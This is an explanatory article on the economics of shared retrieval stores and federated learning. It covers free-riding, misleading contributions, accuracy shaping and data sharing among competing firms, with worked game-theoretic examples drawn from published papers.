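# Contributing to a shared retrieval store: free-riding, harmful contributions and incentives in collaborative learning

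## What a shared retrieval store is and why contributing is a choice

A shared retrieval store is a collection of text passages that several organisations fill together and that a language model searches for material relevant to a question. Organisations may want one because each has too little data to train a good model alone. *CoRAG* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2025) gives the example of competing businesses in one industry. Each has paid heavily for labelled data on how its customers behave, and would be at a disadvantage if a rival saw it. Market research documents and economic analyses are unlabelled and comparatively cheap, so the firms could pool these, keep their customer data private, and jointly train a model that predicts their market better than any they could train alone.

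A firm doesn't have to contribute its best reports to the shared store. It might do just as well by using its rivals' reports and adding none of its own, and those reports might even make its predictions worse. Researchers call each participant in joint training a "client", which may be a firm, a hospital or an AI agent acting for a user. Each client has to decide whether to contribute, and the decision depends on how the system works.

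### How a model uses a store

An ordinary language model answers from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search of stored passages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced a design in which a retriever converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers and scores each passage by how closely its list matches the question's. A reader then takes the question and the k best-scoring passages, known as the "top-k" passages, and writes the answer. Lewis and colleagues used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as their store, cut it into 21 million 100-word chunks, and trained with k at 5 or 10.

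Muhamed and colleagues write the probability of an answer y to a question x as

$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} R(z|x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} G(y_i \mid z, x, y_{1:i-1})$$

Here R(z|x) is the weight the retriever assigns to passage z, and G is the probability the reader assigns to each successive piece of the answer, given the passage, the question and the answer so far. A passage contributed by another client therefore affects an answer directly only if it scores well enough to enter the top k, where it displaces another passage.

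Whether that helps depends on the passage. Suppose a client's question is "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?" and the store holds these three passages:

| Passage | Type for this question |
|---|---|
| "The Danish architect Jørn Utzon won the 1957 competition to design the Sydney Opera House." | Relevant: it contains the answer |
| "The architect Peter Hall took charge of the interiors of the Sydney Opera House in 1966." | Hard negative: it looks relevant to the retriever but does not contain the answer |
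| "Bakers score a loaf before baking so that it expands evenly in the oven." | Irrelevant: it is plainly unrelated |

A passage's type depends on the client's questions. For a client that wants to know who completed the interiors, the second passage is relevant and the first is a hard negative. So a client can contribute accurate, well-written text and still mislead another client's model.

In their experiments, Muhamed and colleagues sorted passages into these types only roughly. They ran a keyword search on each question joined to its answer, then counted a passage as relevant if it ranked in the top five and contained the answer, as a hard negative if it ranked 6 to 50, and as irrelevant otherwise. A passage at rank seven may well contain the answer and still count as a hard negative. The researchers checked 100 question-answer pairs by hand and judged that the cut-offs captured the distinctions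 they intended.

### Training together without showing the data

Firms that refuse to show one another their labelled data can still train a single model on all of it. The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google with mobile phones in mind. In each round a server sends the current model to a random selection of clients. Each selected client trains its copy on its own data and returns the changed parameters, and the server averages them:

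$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n} \, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

The formula weights each client k's parameters in proportion to n<sub>k</sub>, the number of the n training examples that the client holds. The examples never leave the clients.

Averaging two neural networks often doesn't produce a usable one. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two networks performed badly when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network. Federated averaging therefore starts every client from the same model in each round.

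CoRAG combines this method with a shared store in three phases. In the first phase, pretraining, the retriever and reader learn general language skills from a large body of unlabelled text (in the experiments, 350 million passages from Wikipedia and a web crawl). In the second, joint training, each client copies the current retriever and reader, searches the shared store for passages relevant to its own private training questions, and adjusts its copy using those passages and its own answers. A server then averages the copies, and the process repeats; the experiments used eight clients and ten rounds. In the third, each client uses the finished model to answer new questions by searching its own store, which may include passages from the shared store along with new ones.

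The shared store therefore has much of its effect during training. In Muhamed and colleagues' benchmark, the training and test stores have no passages in common, so a client that searched only its own test store could benefit from other clients' passages only through the model's parameters.

### What owners can do with a store and not with a model

A retrieval store holds text, which Lewis and colleagues point out people can read and edit. They tested how replacing the store changes a model's answers when the model isn't retrained. They asked the model who held each of 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia as its store, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the store and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% in one direction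 and 4% in the other.

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model's parameters only on public-domain and permissively licensed text, and put copyrighted or private text in a store that the model searches only while answering. The system can trace a prediction back to sentences in the store, so their owner can be credited, and owners can withdraw by deleting their text. Min and colleagues call removing data from trained parameters infeasible, and describe tracing a model's output to its training data as difficult at scale.

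In a jointly trained model, the clients' influences mix, which makes it hard to remove just one. In *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) argue that a client's effect on the final parameters depends on when it took part and on how closely its updates became tied to those of other clients. People may want to remove a client because privacy law requires it or because its data turns out to be corrupted, poor or malicious. Doing so cleanly means retraining from the start without that client. Nguyen and Pham's shortcut retrains with only a selected few of the remaining clients. On image classifiers, it cut communication by about 69% and computation by 57–61% compared with full retraining, but it still takes far more work than deleting a passage from a retrieval store.

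A CoRAG client faces both situations at once. If it withdraws its market reports from the shared store, later searches will not find them, but the withdrawal does not undo the rounds in which other clients trained on them. Min and colleagues avoid this problem by never training on the text in their store. Sharing readable text also carries a risk for its owner, since any client that can read a passage can keep a copy.

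### Pooled stores and federated retrieval

A model can also search other organisations' text without anyone pooling it. In federated retrieval, the owners keep their passages and the system sends the question to them. *Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chakraborty, Dahal and Gupta, 2025) maps 18 studies of such systems, among which healthcare is the most common application. It traces the idea to older search methods that merged results from separate collections without a central index.

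Shams Saryazd and Gandomi (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Adaptive Client Selection for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, simulate a fairly simple version of federated retrieval. For each question, a coordinator picks three of ten clients. Each searches its own collection and returns eight passages, and the coordinator keeps the best eight overall for the reader. Owners disclose less than they would in a pool, but the chosen clients still see the question and the coordinator sees the passages they return.

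Other designs limit disclosure further. In *Beyond Raw Context Transfer* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), clients return numerical representations of passages and never the text, although these still leak some information. *Federated Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) has each owner send a limited extract from a private knowledge graph, and the server records which client supplied it. In *FD-RAG* (Gao, Yang and Li, 2026), documents stay on each device, but the devices distil them into question-answer pairs, anonymise those, and upload them to a common bank.

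For incentives, the main difference between pooling and querying is how easily the group can shut out a client that contributes nothing. In federated retrieval, an owner answers one query at a time and can refuse the next. A pooled store needs access control, which search software can provide. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes indexes that confine each search to the passages a user's role permits. Splitting the index by role worked best where users could see only a small part of the collection, while filtering one common index worked best where they could see most of it. With such controls, the operator of a pooled store can open it to everyone or restrict it to contributors. However, a client that is shut out later keeps any passages it has already copied and any trained model it has already received.

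### The temptation to withhold

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and excludable if its provider can keep non-payers from using it. Passages are non-rival, since a hundred clients can search a report as well as one can. A report's commercial value may still fall as competitors read it, and Muhamed and colleagues expect clients with many relevant passages to hesitate to contribute for that reason. An open store is also non-excludable, which makes it a public good, like street lighting. If only members can search the store, it is a club good.

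Public goods invite free-riding, which means using what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026) treats a model's accuracy as a public good. Each user who leaves their data in the model helps keep it accurate for everyone, but each also has a reason to withdraw their data and hope that the others don't. Free-riders can also pretend to take part. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) describes clients that send the server's own model back unchanged, or add a little noise so that it looks as if they trained it. The equivalent in a shared store would be contributing many passages that nobody needs.

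In a hypothetical example, two firms are deciding whether to contribute reports to an open store. Each would gain 5 from the other's reports and lose 2 by contributing its own. If both contribute, each ends up with 3. If only one contributes, it ends up with −2 and the other with 5. Each firm is better off by 2 if it withholds, whatever the other does, so neither contributes and both get 0. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice.

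Now suppose only firms that contribute can use the store. If one firm contributes, the other gets 3 by contributing and 0 by withholding, so mutual contribution becomes an equilibrium. Mutual withholding is still an equilibrium too, because a firm that contributes alone is worse off and has nothing in the store to use. Access rules can therefore make cooperation stable, but they don't guarantee that it starts.

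Individual rationality is a separate condition, which requires that a client do at least as well by joining as by training alone. *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) requires a party's reward to exceed what the party could achieve by itself. Mutual contribution to the open store meets this condition because each firm gets 3 instead of 0, but it isn't an equilibrium because either firm could get 5 by withholding. A scheme can therefore fail even if it leaves everyone better off than working alone. Muhamed and colleagues model the choice as a participation game in which each client contributes all of its passages or none.

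### Harm from what others contribute

A client may worry about giving without return, which is the problem of free-riding, and also about receiving harmful contributions. A harmful contribution is a passage or data set that lowers another client's performance, whether by accident or by design. It can come from a generous client as easily as from a hostile one, while a free-rider that adds nothing to the store does no such harm. A rule that rewards clients for the number of passages they add would discourage free-riding but could fill the store with hard negatives.

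The passages themselves can cause harm. When the passage about the interiors enters the top k, the reader answers "Peter Hall". The client can at least look at what its model retrieved, find the passage and ask for its removal. Shams Saryazd and Gandomi acknowledge that federated retrieval does not prevent this kind of harm, because a client that advertises a misleading description of its collection can attract queries and return irrelevant or poisoned text.

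Harm can also spread through the averaged model. A client trains its copy on misleading passages, or on wrong labels of its own, and the server averages the result into the model that everyone receives. A client that never retrieved the misleading passages can still end up with a worse model. Benefits seem to spread the same way, since Muhamed and colleagues report that joint training passes gains from one client's relevant passages to the others. Tracing the damage is much harder here, because federated averaging does not require the server to know which client sent which update. McMahan and colleagues present this as a privacy advantage, and they list corrupted updates among the practical problems their study leaves aside.

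## Game models of free-riding

Muhamed and colleagues set out their participation game in an appendix to the CoRAG paper. A client's payoff is the improvement in its model minus the cost of contributing:

$$U_i(a) = f_i\big(P_i \cup P_{\text{shared}}(a)\big) - f_i(P_i) - c_i a_i$$

Here P<sub>i</sub> is client i's own set of passages, and f<sub>i</sub>(P) is the performance of its model when trained with the passages P. The list a records every client's choice, with a<sub>i</sub> equal to 1 if client i contributes and 0 if it doesn't. P<sub>shared</sub>(a) is the store that results from those choices. The cost c<sub>i</sub> is always above zero, and could include the work of preparing documents and the commercial value of keeping them secret.

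To say how much a given store helps, Muhamed and colleagues estimate performance by counting passages of each type:

$$\text{performance} \approx \alpha \times \text{relevant} + \gamma \times \text{irrelevant} - \beta \times \text{hard negatives}$$

The three counts are the numbers of passages in P of each type for client i. The weights are positive, with α > γ > β, so one irrelevant passage helps more than one hard negative hurts. The estimate is crude. It implies that a client could improve its model without limit by adding irrelevant passages, but in the researchers' own tests, discarding most of the hard negatives and irrelevant passages barely changed accuracy. It is still useful for seeing how the incentives work.

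### Why contributing never pays in an open store

A client always has its own passages, whether or not it shares them. The set P<sub>i</sub> ∪ P<sub>shared</sub> is therefore the same for client i in both cases, and the difference between its two payoffs is simply

$$U_i(\text{contribute}) - U_i(\text{withhold}) = -c_i$$

Contributing gives the client no benefit and lowers its payoff by c<sub>i</sub>, whatever the other clients do. In the only Nash equilibrium, therefore, no client contributes and the store is empty.

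Muhamed and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They state that a client contributes in equilibrium exactly when

$$f_i\big(P_i \cup P_{\text{shared}}\big) - f_i(P_i) \ge c_i$$

This condition compares contributing with a payoff of zero. It would be right if a client that stayed out could "only use their local passages", as they write. But their payoff formula lets a non-contributor train with everyone else's passages too. The formula describes an open store, and the condition holds only for a members-only store, where the payoff should be

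$$U_i(a) = a_i\Big[f_i\big(P_i \cup P_{\text{shared}}(a)\big) - f_i(P_i) - c_i\Big]$$

Muhamed and colleagues propose rewards, tiered access and reputation scores to encourage contributions. In an open store, these incentives would have to make up for everything a client loses by contributing. They could be weaker in a members-only store, where access to the other clients' passages may already make up for most or all of that loss.

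### Three clients and two kinds of store

Suppose three clients hold separate sets of passages. Each set gives every other client 10 relevant passages, 8 hard negatives and 5 irrelevant passages. Let α = 3, γ = 2 and β = 1, and let contributing cost 20. One set is then worth 30 − 8 + 10 = 32 to each of the other clients. A client's payoff depends on how many of the other two contribute:

| Others who contribute | Client contributes (either store) | Client withholds, open store | Client withholds, members-only store |
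|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 32 | 0 |
| 2 | 44 | 64 | 0 |

In the open store, withholding is better by 20 in every row, so nobody contributes and everyone gets 0. If all three contributed, each would get 44.

In the members-only store, a client does better by contributing if at least one other client contributes. Everyone contributing is an equilibrium, because a client that left would drop from 44 to 0. No one contributing is also an equilibrium, because a client that contributed alone would lose 20. A store with exactly two members is not stable, because the third client would gain 44 by joining.

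The equilibrium the clients reach depends on what they expect of each other. If a client thinks that each of the others will independently contribute with probability p, its expected payoff from contributing is 64p − 20, so it should contribute if p is above about 31%. The operator could also remove the risk of contributing alone by stocking the store itself. If it adds passages worth more than 20 to each client, even a client that contributes alone gains, and "none contribute" is no longer an equilibrium.

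Swope, an economist at the US Naval Academy, describes the same change in public goods games generally. Excluding people who contribute less than a set minimum turns the game into a coordination game with several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. Swope also points out that exclusion is wasteful when the good is non-rival. If contributing cost one of the three clients 70, it would stay out and lose passages worth 64 to it, although the others could have let it search them for free.

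The members-only result also depends on how many passages are misleading. If each set contains h hard negatives for every other client, the set is worth 40 − h to each of them, and a client that joins two others gets 2(40 − h) − 20. This is negative when h is above 30, so the client does better by staying out. When h is between 20 and 30, a client benefits from joining only if both of the others contribute, which makes cooperation harder to start.

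A single client can cause the same collapse. Suppose clients A and B hold the original sets, but client C's set gives each of them 53 hard negatives instead of 8, so that it is worth −13 to each. If all three contribute, C gets 44, while A and B each get 32 − 13 − 20 = −1 and would rather leave. A and B would each get 12 in a store of their own, but C would gain by joining them and could do so, because the only condition for membership is contributing. The only equilibrium is therefore the empty store. A members-only rule deals with free-riding, but A and B also need a way to check C's passages or keep C out.

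### How much data each client collects

The participation game takes each client's passages as given. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, ask how much data clients would collect in the first place. Their data points are training examples that clients send to a server, not passages in a store, but the incentive problem is much the same. All the clients want a model for the same task and draw their data from the same source. A client that collects m data points and works alone has utility

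$$u_i(m) = a(m) - c_i m$$

where a(m) is the accuracy of a model trained on m data points and c<sub>i</sub> is the client's cost per data point, in the same units as accuracy. Accuracy is zero until the client has some minimum amount of data, and then rises by less and less with each additional data point. One of the accuracy functions that Karimireddy and colleagues use, with particular numbers filled in, is

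$$a(m) = 0.95 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{m}}$$

or zero where this would be negative.

Suppose each data point costs 0.001. A client working alone collects data until one more data point would add less than 0.001 to its accuracy. The slope of a(m) is m<sup>−3/2</sup>, which equals 0.001 at m = 100. The client's accuracy is then 0.75, its cost is 0.10 and its utility is 0.65.

Now suppose ten such clients pool their data, and the server gives each a model trained on all of it, as is normal in federated learning. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, the clients together collect only as much data as the client with the lowest cost would have collected alone. They call this result "catastrophic free-riding".

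The proof starts with the lowest-cost client, which collects data until the next data point is worth no more than its cost. Every other client already has a model trained on that data and faces at least as high a cost for the next point, so it collects nothing. If all ten clients have the same cost, they could split the work in any way, but the total is still 100 data points. When one client collects them all, its utility is 0.65 and each of the other nine has 0.75.

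The ten clients would do much better if they collected about 464 data points between them, or 46 each. This maximizes their combined utility and gives each client an accuracy of 0.86 and a utility of 0.81. But it is not an equilibrium, because a client that stopped collecting would gain 0.046 in utility from not collecting and lose only about 0.005 from lower accuracy.

Karimireddy and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example. A government might require manufacturers to share their driving data, hoping to give each of them far more. But each manufacturer could respond by collecting less, and end up with about as much data as before.

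The outcome is worse when the task costs too much for any client to attempt alone, which happens with the accuracy function above when a data point costs more than about 0.032. Since no client would collect data by itself, none collects any for the pool, even if ten of them could easily cover the cost together.

The free-riding result also holds without this accuracy function. *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from a standard formula for how fast distributed training converges. It finds that a client's best contribution is the amount it would collect alone minus everything the others contribute, or zero if the others already contribute that much.

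### Accuracy shaping

Karimireddy and colleagues' solution is to give each client a model whose accuracy depends on how much data it contributed. They call this accuracy shaping. The server can make a less accurate model by training on only part of the data or by adding noise, and no money changes hands. If client i contributes m<sub>i</sub> data points, it receives a model with accuracy

$$
\begin{cases}
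a(m_i) & \text{if } m_i \le m_i^{\text{solo}} \\
a(m_i^{\text{solo}}) + (c_i + \varepsilon)(m_i - m_i^{\text{solo}}) & \text{if } m_i^{\text{solo}} \le m_i \le m_i^{\text{max}} \\
a\big(\sum_j m_j\big) & \text{if } m_i \ge m_i^{\text{max}}
\end{cases}
$$

The solo amount is how much data the client would collect if it worked alone. Up to that amount, the client gets nothing from the others' data, but it has reason to collect that much anyway. Beyond it, each additional data point raises the accuracy of the client's model by the data point's cost plus a small bonus, ε. This continues up to the maximum amount, where the client receives the best model the server can train.

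In the example with ten clients, the solo amount is 100. Ignoring the small bonus, the maximum amount solves

$$0.95 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{10m}} = 0.75 + 0.001(m - 100)$$

which gives m ≈ 261. The clients contribute about 2,610 data points in total, compared with 100 under open access. If nine clients each contribute 261, the tenth faces these choices:

| Tenth client contributes | Accuracy, open access | Utility, open access | Accuracy, shaping | Utility, shaping |
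|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.810 | 0.750 | 0.650 |
| 200 | 0.910 | 0.710 | 0.850 | 0.650 |
| 261 | 0.911 | 0.650 | 0.911 | 0.650 |
| 400 | 0.912 | 0.512 | 0.912 | 0.512 |

The client does best by contributing nothing under open access. Under shaping, it does equally well contributing any amount between 100 and 261, and the bonus gives it a reason to choose 261.

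Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no other rule could collect more data if clients are free to work alone. To persuade a client to contribute m data points, the server must leave it at least as well off as it would be alone, so the client's model must have an accuracy of at least a(m<sub>solo</sub>) + c(m − m<sub>solo</sub>). The server also can't provide a better model than the one it trains on everyone's data. The client's maximum contribution is the value of m at which these two limits meet, and it rises as the other clients contribute more.

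At this equilibrium, every client gets the full model, and the server never has to carry out its threat to withhold accuracy. But the clients are no better off than they were alone. Each still has a utility of 0.65, because the burden of collecting more data cancels out the whole benefit of the better model. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the benefit goes to the people who use the final model. This arrangement makes sense for self-driving cars, where a more accurate model may save lives, but it is less attractive to ten firms that only want to predict their own market.

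The server could let clients keep more of the benefit by offering a larger bonus. With ε = 0.0001, a tenth of the cost of a data point, each client would contribute about 245 data points and have a utility of about 0.66.

Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, use almost the same utility function but a different rule, under which every pair of clients swaps data one for one, up to the smaller of the two amounts they have collected. They prove that the best equilibrium under this rule is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other set of choices would make one client better off without making another worse off.

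In the example with ten clients, each data point that a client collects brings it nine more, as long as the others have enough to swap. "Everyone collects 46" is then an equilibrium, and it gives the clients the highest combined utility they can reach:

| Arrangement | Total data points collected | Accuracy | Utility of each client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client works alone | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
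| Open access | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Accuracy shaping | about 2,610 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| One-for-one exchange | about 464 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

So accuracy shaping is the better rule for an operator that wants as much data as possible, and one-for-one exchange is better for the clients.

Shaping can also make possible a task that no client would attempt alone. If a data point costs 0.04, ten clients can sustain a total of about 202 data points. But it is then also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, as in a members-only store. Karimireddy and colleagues think clients are unlikely to get stuck there because their utility would be lower, but by their own calculation it would be lower only by the small bonus. Their other suggestion, that the operator commit to contributing some data itself, is more convincing. In this example, five data points from the operator would be enough to make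 it worthwhile for a client to start.

### Data that differs or does harm

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that every data point is equally useful, whoever supplies it, and call this "a significant limitation". Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, tested the assumption on handwriting samples. They trained classifiers on a fixed number of examples from two clients and varied each client's share. The first client's error fell steadily as more of the examples came from its own data.

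When data differs in this way, free-riding can waste effort as well as reduce the amount of data. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with two clients, Alice and Bob, who both need to label two kinds of case correctly. Suppose 98% of Alice's cases are of the first kind and 98% of Bob's are of the second. If each contributes one labelled example, they will have both kinds about 96% of the time. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice has to label about 50 cases on average to find one of the second kind. This is also an equilibrium, because Bob already has what he needs and Alice can't manage with less. Procaccia and colleagues also show that in other cases even the best equilibrium takes many times more labelling than full cooperation, and that sometimes there is no equilibrium in which each client settles on a definite amount.

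A second assumption is that more data never makes a model worse. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, derive a formula for the error of a jointly trained linear model in which it can. If K clients each hold the same number of examples, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{error} = \sigma^2 + \frac{e - \sigma^2}{K}$$

where e is the error a client would have alone and σ² measures how much the clients' data differ. As more clients join, the error moves from e towards σ². Take σ² = 0.04. Clients with little data, whose error alone is 0.10, get it down to 0.046 in a group of ten. Clients with plenty of data, whose error alone is 0.02, see it rise to 0.038. They would be better off staying apart, even if contributing were free and nobody held back.

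This matters for accuracy shaping because the server rewards clients for the number of data points they contribute. A client could earn the full model with data that makes everyone else's model worse, just as client C could join the members-only store. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, consider hospitals whose clinical protocols differ so much that one hospital's records introduce errors into another's model. They study a rule that charges clients for the harm their data does to others. Under some technical conditions, a client whose data does more harm than good is better off not joining. To apply the rule, the operator has to know how much each client's data helps or hurts each of the others. For a shared store, that would mean knowing which passages are hard negatives for which clients' questions.

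### Costs and data that the operator can't check

Accuracy shaping also requires the server to know each client's data costs, because they determine how much data the client would collect alone and how much accuracy the server offers for each further data point. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this is realistic when everyone can estimate the cost, as with driving a car or paying someone to label an image. It is less realistic for a firm's market research.

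A client can gain by overstating its costs. Suppose one of the ten clients claims that each data point costs it 0.002, when the real cost is 0.001. The server now calculates that this client would collect only 63 data points alone, and offers it 0.002 in accuracy for each additional point. If the others still contribute 261 each, this client gets the full model by contributing about 169. Its accuracy hardly changes, but its utility rises from 0.65 to 0.74.

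Karimireddy and colleagues have a version of their rule for when the server knows only the probability that a client's cost is low or high. The server offers high-cost clients a less demanding target but may also give them a worse model, so that low-cost clients have no reason to pretend their costs are high. The rule collects less data than it would if costs were known, and low-cost clients may keep some of the benefit as an incentive to report their costs truthfully, which economists call an information rent.

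Bornstein and colleagues instead combine a penalty for contributing too little with a contest that rewards clients for reporting their true costs. They also have a more modest aim, that each client contribute only as much as it would have collected alone. The scheme assumes that clients don't know one another's costs and don't collude, which may be hard to guarantee among firms in the same industry.

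Clients might also lie about the data itself. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that every data point is real, and note that if clients kept their data private, the server would need a way to detect fakes. Padding in a shared store raises the same problem. According to *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026), a rule that encourages honest contributions has to value data using information that none of the contributors have. For a shared store, this could be a set of test questions that the operator keeps secret. Clients could then earn access by improving the answers to those questions, not just by adding text.

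### Whether exclusion survives copying

Members-only access and accuracy shaping both work by withholding something from clients that don't contribute. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible in federated learning. Procaccia and colleagues describe the shared model as a non-excludable public good, because every client benefits once it exists. Alkarmi and colleagues treat it as excludable and assume that clients outside the group get no benefit from the others' data.

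Whether the server can effectively threaten clients with a worse model depends on how the model is trained. In Karimireddy and colleagues' scheme, clients send their data to a server, which trains the models and can decide what to give back. In federated averaging, clients receive the current model in every round. A client in CoRAG could take part in nine of the ten rounds, keep the model it had then, and ignore any worse one that the server offered at the end. *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (2023) extends accuracy shaping to clients that keep their data to themselves and whose data differ. Even so, the threat of a worse model has little effect on a client that already has a good one.

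Text is even harder to withhold. Hakim and colleagues point out that a client that has collected data can share it with any number of others at no further cost. This makes pooling efficient, but it also means that one member could pass the whole store to an outsider. None of these models includes that possibility.

Copying also weakens the incentive for existing members. Suppose all three clients in the members-only store contribute, and a year later each must decide whether to spend another 20 on adding new reports. A client that copied last year's passages keeps their value of 64 whether or not it contributes again, so it will do so only if it expects the other two clients' new reports to be worth at least 20 to it in total. Giving access only to contributors, as some credit bureaus do, is therefore more likely to keep members contributing when the information soon goes out of date. Firms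 have more reason to stay in a pool of weekly price reports than in a pool of reference material, which they may need only once.

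## Game models of rivals and clients with different needs

In the games so far, each client cares only about its own model and costs. Competing firms also care how good one another's models are. Muhamed and colleagues' participation game can include this concern only as part of a fixed cost of contributing, but what a firm loses by helping a rival depends on what the rival sells and how much the rival already knows.

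Suppose the three clients in the example are rivals, and each loses d points for every point by which another client's model improves. A client that joins the other two in the members-only store still gains 44 points, but it gives each of them passages worth 32, so its overall gain is 44 − 64d. It stays out if d is above about 0.69. If only one other client has contributed, the gain is 12 − 32d, which is negative when d is above 0.375, so rivalry also makes cooperation harder to start. In the open store, a client that contributes now loses 20 + 64d points instead of 20.

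### How shared data changes prices and profits

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, derive the loss from a standard economic model of a market. Their example is a city with a few taxi companies, which train models on trip data to schedule their drivers. A better model lowers a company's cost per kilometre. With two companies, each chooses how many kilometres q to offer, and the price it can charge is

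$$p_i = 1 - q_i - \gamma q_j$$

Here γ measures how similar the two services are. At 0, one company's sales don't affect the other's price, and near 1 customers hardly distinguish between them. A company with n data points has a cost per kilometre of

$$c(n) = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

where a is the cost with a perfect model, b is how much a model can save, and β is higher for tasks that are easier to learn. When each company chooses its best quantity given the other's, company i's profit is

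$$\Pi_i = \left(\frac{2 - \gamma - 2c_i + \gamma c_j}{4 - \gamma^2}\right)^2$$

A company gains when its own cost falls and loses when its rival's cost falls, and the loss is larger when their services are more alike.

Suppose company A has 1,600 trip records, company B has 900, and the cost is 0.2 + 6/√n. Alone, their costs are 0.35 and 0.40. If they pool their records, both costs fall to 0.32:

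| Similarity and arrangement | A's profit | B's profit | A's price | B's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, no sharing | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| γ = 0.5, full sharing | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| γ = 0.9, no sharing | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| γ = 0.9, full sharing | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| γ = 0.9, A shares 32% and B shares all | 0.060 | 0.044 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Customers pay less whenever the companies share. B always gains from full sharing, but A gains only if γ is below 0.75. If the companies compete on price, which is usually fiercer than competing on quantity, the limit drops to about 0.61. The limit also drops when the task is easier, because A then has less to learn from B's records. Two companies with equal amounts of data gain from sharing at any γ below 1 when they compete on quantity.

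The last row of the table shows what happens if the companies can bargain over how much data to share. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that the companies settle on the amounts that maximize A's gain multiplied by B's gain, a standard model of bargaining. The smaller company then shares all its data and the larger one shares part. If A had ten times as much data as B, A would share less than 1% of its data. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's simulations with three or four companies, the companies formed smaller sharing groups when their products were more similar or the task was easier.

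A firm deciding whether to share market reports also has to compare its own savings with its rival's. But it can't do this by counting documents, as the taxi companies can by counting trips, because B's 900 reports might answer none of A's questions or might cause A's model to give wrong answers. In the taxi model, all records are equally useful, so only the number shared matters, but a firm that shares a third of its reports can pick the third that helps its rivals least.

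### Equal gains and exclusive groups

Some firms compete mainly on the quality of their recommendations. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) models a firm's profit as its market share multiplied by its precision, the chance that a visitor accepts its offer. Firms with higher precision attract more visitors.

If two firms have 400 and 100 data points, and their precision follows the accuracy function from the data-collection game, 0.95 − 2/√m, their precisions are 0.85 and 0.75. If market shares are proportional to precision, the larger firm has 53% of the market. Pooling all their data would raise both precisions to 0.861 but cut the larger firm's share to 50% and its profit from 0.452 to 0.430.

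Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose a contract that raises every firm's precision by the same percentage. The larger firm receives all 100 of the smaller firm's data points, and the smaller firm receives only about 10 in return. Both firms' precision and profits then rise by 1.2%, and their market shares stay the same. No other arrangement would make either firm better off without hurting the other.

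A firm could try to cheat by hiding some of its data. It could still use the hidden data, and its rivals would improve less, but it would receive less from them. Colin-Mourre and colleagues proved that hiding data never benefits a firm if additional data brings diminishing returns. They tested the contract on hotel bookings from Expedia, dividing 20,000 records among two to ten simulated firms. The contract raised profits by 8% to 68%. The precision curves didn't quite meet the proof's condition, but if only one firm hid data, it could gain at most 0.04%, and when two firms did, the largest gain was 1.4%.

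Of these results, this one is the closest to the problem of withheld documents. It relies on firms being unable to overstate what they have, because they must hand over every record they declare. This requirement protects a pool of real bookings better than a store of text, where a firm can pad its contribution. A store would also have to give each client access to a different amount of text.

Even if every firm gains from sharing, some may gain more by leaving together. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) calls an exchange stable if no group of firms could leave, share only among themselves, and all increase their market shares. A departure makes the exchange unstable only if the group would gain even when the remaining firms pool everything they have.

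Suppose three identical firms all share with one another and have a third of the market each. Two of them could shut out the third and take half each. If customers always choose the most accurate firm, that pair is stable, because the third firm can make no offer that would benefit both itself and a member of the pair. Tang and colleagues prove that such markets always have at least one stable exchange.

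The pair breaks up if customers respond more gradually. The third firm can offer one member all its data and ask for only a little in return. That member becomes the most accurate firm, and the third firm wins a few customers where it had none. Tang and colleagues show that markets like this may have no stable exchange. They also prove that a stable exchange exists if the members of each group split their revenue equally, although competing firms may be reluctant to do so and competition law may forbid it.

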